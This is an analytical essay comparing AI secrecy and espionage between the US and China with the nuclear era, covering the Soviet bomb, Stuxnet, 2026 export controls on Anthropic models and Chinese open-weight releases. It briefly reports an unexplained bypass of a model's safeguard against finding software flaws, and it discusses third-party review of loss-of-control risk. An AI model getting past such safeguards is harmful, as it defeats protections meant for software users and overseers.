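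Seized uranium may have saved the Soviet atomic project as much time as stolen secrets did. According to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000), Soviet teams found about 300 tons of uranium compounds in defeated Germany, enough to start the first two reactors. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, reportedly thought this saved a year. Chernyshev quotes him as saying that 100 tons of it brought the reactor forward by "several years". Both estimates come from Kurchatov's conversations with his colleague Yulii Khariton, so they are not independent.

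Stolen ideas also helped the Soviets get around a shortage of materials. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore. With their poorer ore, the Soviets could make plutonium faster and more cheaply than they could separate enough uranium-235 for a simpler bomb. But a plutonium bomb required the more complicated implosion design, which Fuchs and Hall supplied. A stolen training method could weaken export controls on AI chips in the same way.

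Even good intelligence did not make Soviet leaders hurry. Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief, suspected that the reports were a trick to make his country waste money, and the crash program began only after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The bombings also proved that an atomic bomb would work. A CIA history calls that certainty an "incalculable advantage" for the Soviets and lists it among the reasons American analysts misjudged their progress. The historian Houghton writes that the American consensus had been that the Soviets would probably not have a bomb before 1953. Releasing an AI model similarly shows competitors that its capabilities are achievable.

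Secrecy can also reveal progress. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov warned Stalin of the danger after noticing that British and American scientists had almost stopped publishing on nuclear fission. An AI company that suddenly stops publishing on a topic may similarly suggest to its rivals where to look.

Fuchs also revealed how few bombs the United States had. Carnegie Quarterly gives nine in 1946 and 56 in 1948, while Chernyshev gives 11 and 110, but either stockpile was too small to threaten the whole Soviet Union. Stalin took a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe. He might have done so anyway, but in this case learning about the leading country's progress made the trailing country less afraid of it.

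An AI laboratory that stole a training recipe would be in roughly Kurchatov's position, because it would have to check the recipe and find enough chips to use it. Stolen weights would save far more time. The Soviet bomb ended the American monopoly in 1949 even though the United States had about 50 times as much plutonium. With AI, however, a state that can run far more copies of the same model may keep a large advantage. This is a reason to doubt that espionage could make any AI lead short-lived, a view that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) attributes to other analysts.

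Preventing theft may be harder for a company than it was for the Manhattan Project. When officials suspected scientists at Berkeley of contact with Soviet agents, they had some of them drafted into the military and assigned elsewhere. A company can only dismiss an employee, who may then join a competitor. Most of the atomic spies were volunteers who believed in communism. China has no comparable following among American researchers, but money, patriotism and family ties could motivate some people.

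### The Smyth Report and the McMahon Act

On August 11, 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published an account of how it had made the bomb. The account, by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, described which methods of producing bomb material had worked and roughly how, but left out implosion. In a preface quoted in von Hippel's *Smyth’s Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said the report contained all the scientific information he could safely release. Scientists wanted citizens to understand the weapon, and Groves wanted a clear limit on what the project's tens of thousands of former workers could discuss. He also thought rivals would soon learn the outline anyway.

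The Soviet Union printed 30,000 copies of the Smyth Report in Russian. Engineers new to the field could read it openly, whereas Kurchatov had to hide the spying even from his own physicists and present stolen ideas as his own suggestions. Gordin describes the report as a checklist of problems and a primer for thousands of these engineers. How much time it saved is unknown, because the Soviets were also using stolen material.

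The first edition mentioned that by-products of fission had nearly stopped the American plutonium reactors from working. The censors cut this sentence from the next edition, but it appeared in the Russian translation, whose editors had evidently compared the two. AI companies run the same risk when they revise a technical paper, because a rival that kept the earlier version can see what they removed.

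The physicist Niels Bohr and Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, hoped to prevent an arms race by telling the Soviets about the bomb's development without explaining how to make it. Holloway thinks this probably would not have changed Stalin's mind, because Stalin was worried about the American monopoly, which only a Soviet bomb could end. Disclosure of this kind can correct a rival's mistaken fears, but it does little to reduce a real advantage.

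Congress then moved toward secrecy. Senator Brien McMahon's atomic energy bill originally allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946, while Congress was debating the bill, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes how legislators renamed one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". The McMahon Act, which President Truman signed that August, restricted civilian as well as military data and allowed the death penalty for passing it on.

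The act applied even to Britain, which had begun work on a bomb before the Manhattan Project existed and later sent scientists to join it. A speaker in WGBH's *McMahon Act and the Sharing of Nuclear Information* recalls that the two countries continued to cooperate on uranium supplies and intelligence. But in January 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952. A limited agreement to share technical information collapsed after Fuchs confessed in 1950, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Sputnik alarmed Washington.

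The act came too late to protect the bomb design, which the Soviets already had, and it made an ally repeat work the United States had already done. But American worries about British security were justified, because Donald Maclean, the British diplomat who handled atomic matters in Washington until 1948, was a Soviet spy.

Discovering a theft can therefore end cooperation with countries that had no part in it. If Washington reacted to the theft of an AI model by cutting off its allies, most of them would find it harder to develop a substitute than Britain did, but they could download Chinese open-weight models. A law like the McMahon Act would be harder to apply to AI because companies own the knowledge and sell products based on it, whereas in 1946 the government owned almost all the knowledge being restricted.

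### Reactors in return for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the main precedent for Stafford and Trager's proposal that a leader share knowledge in return for restraint. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to countries that did not have it. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and some could have built a bomb within a few years. They obtained two more articles. Under Article III, inspections must avoid hampering civilian nuclear work, and Article IV commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses.

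About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, but other influences, including American promises to defend allies, also discouraged the rest. Critics argue that civilian aid spread the ability to make weapons. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Stafford and Trager cite three statistical studies, by Matthew Kroenig, by Matthew Fuhrmann, and by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, which suggest that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Fuhrmann also found that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons program.

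These findings are compatible, because aid can make a bomb easier to build while the treaty makes a country less willing to build one. But they are hard to interpret, because a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a reactor, and one that doesn't want a bomb gives up little by signing. Rebecca Gibbons provides more direct evidence that the exchange worked, finding that the prospect of aid persuaded some states to join, particularly after India's test led most suppliers to require nonproliferation commitments. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was a bargain, and points out that the United States also shared nuclear technology with some countries that had not signed.

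The treaty is a poor guide to an agreement between the United States and China because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits for everyone else while continuing to build up their own arsenals. The closest AI equivalent would be the United States and China jointly offering useful systems to countries that agreed not to develop dangerous ones.

AI would also be harder to inspect. Nuclear inspectors can measure how much uranium a plant receives and how far the plant enriches it, but AI, Rendall and colleagues write, "escapes easy counting". Inspectors could count chips, but that would not show how a developer used them. Suppliers can also withhold reactor fuel from a country that breaks its promise, but sharing AI know-how would not give them similar leverage.

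### A safety device for a rival

In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized people from detonating a nuclear weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this was possible: both countries would benefit from avoiding accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

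This is the nuclear case closest to sharing AI safety findings between the United States and China. Washington helped its main rival during the Cold War and asked for no restraint in return. The case is evidence that such sharing is politically possible. It doesn't show how much safer the sharing made anyone, because that depends on what Soviet engineers did with the designs.

A lock on a warhead does not make the explosion bigger, but some AI safety methods do improve the product. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers and makes it both safer and more useful. The precedent therefore best fits safety measures that a developer can explain without revealing how to build a stronger model. Current proposals for sharing safety research try to identify such measures.

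### Did sabotage delay the target or drive it into hiding?

In February 1943, nine Norwegian commandos attacked the Vemork plant in German-occupied Norway, which produced heavy water for Germany's reactor research. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History credits them with setting back the German bomb program. But that program was much less advanced than the Allies feared. Houghton writes that American intelligence discovered in 1944 that Germany would not have a bomb in time to affect the war. An attacker that doesn't know how far a rival's project has progressed may take large risks to stop one that is not close to success.

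Israel's attack on Osirak, an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad, had mixed results. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in June 1981, before it began operating. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower technical path but also led it to start a secret weapons program. Inspectors discovered the extent of that program only after the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq was approaching the ability to build a bomb. Defenders of the attack answer that a working reactor might have given Iraq plutonium sooner. The disagreement is mostly about what Iraq intended before 1981, which is hard to establish.

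Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. It changed their speed while showing the operators normal readings, and probably destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Some American officials thought it had delayed Iran by up to two years, but skeptics noted that Iran replaced the machines within months and that its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

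Iran began building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow before Stuxnet, so fear of air strikes explains the move underground better than Stuxnet does. Open attacks had a clearer effect on inspections. After Israel and the United States bombed Natanz and Fordow in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer confirm where its most highly enriched uranium was.

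Stuxnet is evidence that covert sabotage can damage a project without persuading its owner to stop. A similar attack on a Chinese data center could cause a longer delay, because Iran could make its own replacement centrifuges, whereas a Chinese developer might wait much longer to replace its best chips. But the developer would keep the models it had already trained if it had copies of their weights elsewhere. Large data centers are also harder to hide than centrifuges, though a developer could spread its work across several sites.

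None of these attacks was on a country with nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them, which makes an open attack on either one's data centers much riskier than the raid on Osirak. Even before China had a bomb, the United States decided against attacking its nuclear program. American officials considered an attack in 1963 and 1964 and sounded out the Soviet Union about acting together, but they did not go ahead, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

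## What American companies and the US government withhold

Private AI companies had been withholding their methods for about three years before the US government took a direct part, whereas the government owned its nuclear secrets almost from the start. The companies' motives are hard to judge from the secrecy alone, because keeping a training method secret hides it from American competitors as well as Chinese ones. The reasons a company gave at the time, whom it shut out, and how much money it gave up by doing so are better evidence.

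### From open papers to closed reports

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. As late as 2022, Google's DeepMind published its findings on how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data.

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 broke with earlier practice. It gives test results but omits the model's size, architecture, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index for another 14 months, so the competitors OpenAI had in mind were probably American.

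In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and showed users only a summary of this reasoning. OpenAI said it decided this after weighing user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the unedited reasoning. The full text would also help anyone trying to distill the model, in China or elsewhere. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that displayed all its reasoning, and OpenAI responded by showing more detailed summaries.

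The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. According to one employee, the company had also blocked a paper that compared Gemini unfavorably with GPT-4, and had blocked another that exposed weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation. Those two decisions protected the company's image and its relations with a competitor, and had nothing to do with China. But the six-month delay could matter to Chinese developers, whatever Google's reason for it, because it is nearly as long as the whole American lead.

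The best-known measure of openness is Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in late 2025. The fall is less dramatic than it looks because the 2025 index used different questions and a different set of companies. The index also covers subjects such as labor practices and how customers use a model, so it is only a rough guide to how many algorithmic secrets companies keep.

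The leading American companies reveal much less than before about how to build a strong model, but they now publish long accounts of their models' dangerous abilities and failures. OpenAI also released two open-weight models in August 2025.

### The call to "lock down the labs"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the companies' secrecy was too weak to work. In the essay series Situational Awareness, he wrote that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances, but that thousands of people with almost no vetting knew the most important secrets, and that researchers discussed them at parties. He wanted companies to copy the habits of secretive trading firms immediately. Later, with government help, he wanted them to isolate their data centers from the internet, require security clearances and move researchers into secure rooms. He did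 not expect companies to do this on their own, because one that accepted a 10% slowdown for security would fall behind its competitors.

Aschenbrenner thought algorithmic secrets could be worth a ten- to hundredfold increase in computing power. He estimated that better methods multiply what developers can do with the same chips by about 3.2 each year. At that rate, a seven-month lead in methods is worth about twice as many chips, and gaining a tenfold advantage requires staying two years ahead. The value of secrecy therefore depends heavily on how soon Chinese researchers would find the same ideas themselves. He expected some ideas to be worth more than this average because he thought developers would run out of training text and need a new approach.

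He predicted that without better security, American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, with China about six months behind by CAISI's measure. One would expect a gap of that size if the secrets had leaked, but also if Chinese researchers had made the discoveries independently.

Companies tightened security, though much less than Aschenbrenner wanted. In May 2025, Anthropic began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put sensitive projects into "tents", and that staff could discuss a project only with others in the same tent. OpenAI reportedly sped up these changes after DeepSeek's January release, which OpenAI suspected of relying on distillation. But Meta was also offering OpenAI's researchers enormous pay packages that summer,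 so OpenAI also had reason to protect its secrets from American competitors.

American companies' treatment of Chinese customers is the clearest evidence that they are concerned about China. OpenAI blocked developers in China from its models in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to any company more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever that company operates, and an executive told the Financial Times that this would cost Anthropic low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A rule that singles out Chinese owners and costs that much is hard to explain as ordinary business, although it had some commercial benefits, since a customer that distills a model becomes a competitor and a tough line on China may please American officials.

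### The government starts to control releases

The government's main step in 2026 was to involve itself in who may use new models and when. President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom they would choose together with officials. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license.

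Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. It had tested the model with the government and received its approval, according to a person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain an export license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

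The government believed that someone had found a way to bypass the safeguard that stops Fable 5 from identifying software flaws. Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one of the two legal powers he invoked applies only when there is such a risk. He therefore had to cite one whatever his main concern was, which makes the letter weaker evidence of his motive than it seems. The law firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the claim a factual basis, but it found no precedent for using these powers to require a license for every foreigner in the world.

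The order may also have stemmed from Anthropic's dispute with the administration. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that this led some people to speculate that officials were singling the company out. The government did not publish the order. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to. The public record therefore does not show how much the decision had to do with China.

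The restrictions lasted 19 days. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes his later statement withdrawing the controls on both models, which returned on July 1. The legal claim behind the order may matter for longer. The Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that using software over the internet is not an export. If using a model remotely now counts as an export, the government can decide which foreigners may use any American model.

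OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner notes that this came two weeks after the action against Anthropic, and that OpenAI released the model broadly only after the administration approved in July. He concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion in June.

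The White House finalized its framework for testing AI models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The government refused on October 30, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

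The White House withheld all 30 records that officials had found on its framework for reviewing AI before release, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index, which lists a seven-page framework dated July 31. Officials withheld that document under exemptions for classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and privileged material such as internal deliberations. The exemption for classified information could reflect concern about China, since publishing a threshold would show foreign agencies which AI abilities Washington considers dangerous. The exemption for privileged material has no particular connection to foreign rivals.

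*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders still did not know in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Chinese officials lack this information too. The NSA spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so Beijing may suspect that the 30 days of early access are for preparing attacks. The executive order calls for limits on how the government uses the models, but Chinese officials cannot read those limits and so have little reason to trust them. In Patell and Guest's terms, the secrecy makes it harder for the United States to demonstrate restraint.

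### Announcing a danger and withholding the method

Companies sometimes announce that they have found something dangerous without explaining how. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, Ding's main example of a warning that can alert competitors. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic refused to release the model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous abilities. It gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software.

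Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% were still unpatched, so Anthropic published technical details for only some of the patched ones. Publishing details once a patch exists fits a company worried mainly about attackers better than one trying mainly to protect its techniques, which would have less reason to publish at all.

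The warning helped defenders. With access to the model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The warning also got attention in China, where one cybersecurity analyst compared the new American ability to an automatic weapon and China's to a sword. But OpenAI was already finishing a similar model when Anthropic made its announcement, so the warning cannot have started that project.

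The second case concerns cryptography, the mathematics that protects data on the internet. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. In the statement, they named no algorithm and gave no method. They said that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer federal standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics.

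Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The difference between July and December suggests that Anthropic decided how much to publish based on the danger to existing systems.

A mathematical weakness needs to be kept secret longer than a software bug because a developer can often patch a bug in days, whereas everyone who relies on a weak algorithm has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, and many organizations will probably take longer. In the meantime, anyone who learns how to exploit the weakness could read data that its owners think is safe.

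The companies also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries. Withholding the dates does little to stop an attacker, but makes it harder for competitors to work out how fast the unreleased models are improving. It also prevents outsiders from checking how promptly the companies told the government.

Researchers elsewhere learned from the warning that success is possible, as others had from the bombing of Hiroshima. The remedy is public, so Chinese banks and ministries can also move to quantum-resistant cryptography, but they don't know which of their systems are most exposed, and the US government presumably does. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes how hard the official warnings of December 2 were to interpret. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in one warning, while three agencies including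 the NSA saw no immediate and widespread threat in another.

Announcements like these can also help a company promote itself. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to convince investors that they are growing fast while assuring governments that their models are safe. News that a model is too dangerous to release serves both purposes, because it makes the model look powerful and the company look responsible. The warnings can still be true, and the Firefox repairs show that the Mythos abilities were real.

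### The argument for a longer lead

Anthropic wants the United States to widen its lead over China. Its *2028* (2026), published in May, argues that whoever builds the most capable AI will shape the rules for its use, and that the Chinese Communist Party would use it for surveillance, repression and military power. If a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the party could have used it to break into American infrastructure through flaws that no one else knew about yet.

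The other part of the argument is about safety. Anthropic shares Bostrom's worry about rivals close behind and adds that governments in a close race hesitate to regulate. It considers Chinese developers less careful, noting that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also thinks a large American lead would make China more willing to cooperate on safety.

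Anthropic believes that Chinese companies keep up by getting around chip controls and by distilling American models. It estimates that the United States could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped both. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, gave a similar estimate in July. He put the lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 without distillation. By his figures, distillation has cut the US lead roughly in half, but he did not explain how he arrived at them.

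Aschenbrenner considered secret methods much more important to keeping a lead than export controls. Anthropic regards chips as the main constraint, because finding better methods takes many experiments, which need many chips. Aschenbrenner's own figure for how fast methods improve gives some support to Anthropic. If they improve 3.2-fold a year, the nine-to-one advantage in computing capacity that Parrack estimates equals about 23 months of improvement in methods. The measured lead is only about seven months, so something offsets most of that advantage. It could be copying, as Anthropic believes, but American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers and to repeat one another's research.

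A common objection is that a shortage of chips forces Chinese developers to become more efficient. Anthropic replies that these developers' innovations have so far not made up for the shortage. That was reasonable in May, and Kimi K3's later success does not clearly refute it, since the best American models remained ahead.

A bigger weakness in the safety argument is that American companies also compete with each other. OpenAI would face pressure from Anthropic and Google even if China were two years behind. A longer lead over China would allow a pause only if the American companies agreed to one or the government required it, and *2028* does not explain how either would happen.

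A longer lead would also delay dangerous Chinese models but not prevent them. With a lag of 24 months, Chinese developers would match the American models of 2026, including Mythos Preview, in 2028. Defenders would have more time to prepare, which is valuable only if they use it.

Anthropic's claim that a large lead would encourage cooperation assumes that China would respond to weakness by negotiating. But Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival facing permanent defeat has a reason to attack, and in Stafford and Trager's model, a competitor that is far behind but still benefits from its own research does not give up. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policy, which would weaken its Chinese competitors. That is a reason to check its figures, though its ban on Chinese-owned customers suggests that it holds the view sincerely.

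### What secrecy costs outside reviewers

Secrecy aimed at competitors also affects people who check whether AI is safe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent months gathering information from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for a report on the risk that companies lose control of their AI systems. A METR staff member describes the process in Planned Obsolescence.

METR had to justify in advance every piece of information it wanted to publish, so it chose its argument about risk before it knew the facts and wrote questions clearly connected to that argument. For example, it asked whether the companies' models reasoned in a form that humans cannot read, and all four companies answered that theirs did not. It could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although the answer might have revealed a danger nobody had thought of. A friend of the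 staff member compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the material. When the group could talk to other experts, those experts raised many considerations it had missed. In another exercise, a single employee tested a company's defenses from the inside for three weeks and could not tell even his manager how the test was going.

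This account comes from one person whose organization wants more access, and it doesn't identify any specific danger that METR missed. But the delay and the narrow questions result directly from the rules, whatever the companies' motives. The staff member acknowledges that publishing everything would destroy very valuable trade secrets and give up much of the American lead over China. METR is instead trying to place more reviewers inside companies. These reviewers could ask open-ended questions without revealing the answers to a rival, but the public would have to trust their conclusions without seeing all the evidence.

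## What Chinese developers and the Chinese state give away and withhold

Since late 2024, several of China's leading AI developers have released much of what American companies stopped publishing. They share model weights and long accounts of how they trained the models, but rarely the training data. The Chinese government praises this openness when speaking abroad, but in October 2026 it proposed export controls that would give it more say over where the most advanced technology goes.

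### What a release contains

DeepSeek set the pattern for Chinese developers' releases. In December 2024 it released the weights of its V3 model with a technical report that described the architecture in detail and put the cost of training at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. In January 2025 it released the weights and a technical report for R1, a reasoning model similar to OpenAI's o1. R1's license lets anyone modify the model and sell the result.

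The R1 report explained a cheap way to train such a model. The model tries the same problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s,

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the average reward for the group and s is the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Comparing attempts with each other avoids the cost of training a second large model to judge them. DeepSeek also described two approaches that had failed, which could save competitors from repeating those experiments.

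DeepSeek withheld its training data and its complete training code. Within days, Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models, started a project to reconstruct them. DeepSeek published some of its software for training and serving models efficiently that February.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a more recent and much larger example. Moonshot introduced it on July 16, 2026, describing it on Kimi's website as the first open model of its size class, and released the weights on July 27 (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). The company's announcement, 月之暗面's *Kimi K3开放日* (月之暗面 is Moonshot's Chinese name), lists a technical report and three pieces of software used in training that were released with the weights, but no training data. The report covers the architecture and training methods and includes ablations, experiments that remove one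 component at a time to measure its contribution. One of the pieces of software, FlashKDA, speeds up part of the model's work by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 on the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls.

Anyone may download K3, but few organizations can run it. The model contains 896 specialized blocks, called experts, and uses only 16 for each piece of text. This saves computation, but the hardware still has to hold all 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill about 30 H20 chips with 96 gigabytes of memory apiece. The license lets companies freely use K3 for internal research or build it into products for end users, but sets further terms for other uses.

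Moonshot AI estimates that K3's new methods get 2.5 times as much capability as before from the same computing power. If every Chinese developer used these methods and no American company had anything as good, the nine-to-one American advantage in computing capacity would shrink to the equivalent of less than four to one. Because Moonshot published the methods, American companies can use them too and restore the original ratio. They may already have had similar methods, in which case Moonshot gave away less than it seems.

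### Who uses the models and methods

Chinese models are now the most popular open models. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that they had passed American models in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that developers had built more new models on them than on American ones. His testimony, Chan (2026), *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, adds that Alibaba's Qwen models had overtaken Meta's Llama, once the standard choice. Their lead was small at first. A study by MIT and Hugging Face, which the Financial Times reported in November 2025, found that Chinese models made up 17% of the past year's downloads and American models 15.8%.

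Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because a program may fetch the same model thousands of times, and a company may download a model and never use it. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, measured use directly. Chinese open-weight models handled about 13% of its traffic on average in the year to November 2025, up from about 1% in late 2024. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who shop around, so the share in the whole market was probably lower. Chan points out that American companies still earn far more from their models.

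Some American developers build directly on Chinese weights. Cursor, which makes programming tools, acknowledged in March 2026 that it had trained its Composer 2 model starting from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. American developers also use Chinese models' answers and training methods. Nvidia trained its 2025 Llama-Nemotron reasoning models partly on answers from DeepSeek's R1 and used DeepSeek's group-comparison method for the largest of them. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, used a version of the same method for its Olmo 3 models.

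It is harder to tell what the leading American developers have learned, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reveal so little about their training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in January 2025 that American and Chinese laboratories would both soon apply DeepSeek's efficiency methods to much more expensive models, but outsiders cannot check whether the American ones did. The public record therefore probably understates how much American developers gain from Chinese openness.

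Chinese developers also learn from each other. Z.ai adopted a form of attention that DeepSeek had invented to reduce computation, and Moonshot's K3 uses a variant of another DeepSeek design. This sharing saves them scarce chips. Ideas also move from the United States to China. Moonshot's earlier K2 model used an improved version of Muon, an optimizer that American researchers had published in 2024.

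### Why the companies publish

The patent models suggest that a company that is behind loses little by giving its model away. Differences among Chinese companies fit this explanation. ByteDance, whose Doubao is one of China's most popular chatbots, keeps its best models closed. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which had far fewer customers to lose, published theirs. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, defended closed models in 2024, but Baidu released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025, after DeepSeek's success. It then kept ERNIE 5.0 closed.

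A shortage of chips gives companies another reason to release weights, because customers can then run the model on their own hardware. DeepSeek temporarily stopped accepting new payments for its developer service in February 2025 because it lacked server capacity, and Moonshot AI describes the computing power available for K3 as "not ample". But the shortage doesn't explain why a company would give its weights away instead of licensing them to a few paying hosts, or why it would publish its training methods.

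Recruitment and prestige explain the technical reports better. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese publication 暗涌 in July 2024 that the company lost nothing by publishing, that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work, and that openness helps attract talent. He thought secrecy protected a company only temporarily and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team's experience. Liang had an interest in presenting his company this way, but he said this six months before R1 made DeepSeek famous, and the company has kept publishing since.

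There is less evidence that the state directed these releases. The government endorsed open-source software in its 2021 five-year plan and called for an open-source AI ecosystem in 2025. But a hedge fund that Liang had founded financed DeepSeek, and ByteDance and Baidu could hardly have kept their best models closed if the government had ordered all developers to release theirs. The state has since become more active in helping companies sell abroad. In August 2026, China's internet regulator issued a plan to help digital and AI companies compete internationally through 2030, according to the research firm Trivium China.

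These explanations can all be partly true, and they apply to different parts of a release. Weak sales and scarce chips are good reasons to give away weights, wanting to recruit researchers is a good reason to publish methods, and government support makes both easier.

### Is China a fast follower?

American analysts often describe China as a fast follower that lets American companies pay to discover what works, then reproduces the result cheaply and spreads it widely. R1 is the standard example because it came only four months after o1, whose full reasoning OpenAI had hidden. Knowing that the approach worked probably helped DeepSeek, even without knowing how OpenAI had done it, and distillation may have helped too.

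The account of Chinese developers as followers fits the timing of major advances better than it fits their research. Chan attributes China's position close behind the United States partly to distillation, smuggled chips and the use of data centers abroad, but also credits Chinese developers with real innovations, mostly in efficiency. Liang rejected the role of follower, telling 暗涌 that China should become a contributor and stop free riding on others' discoveries.

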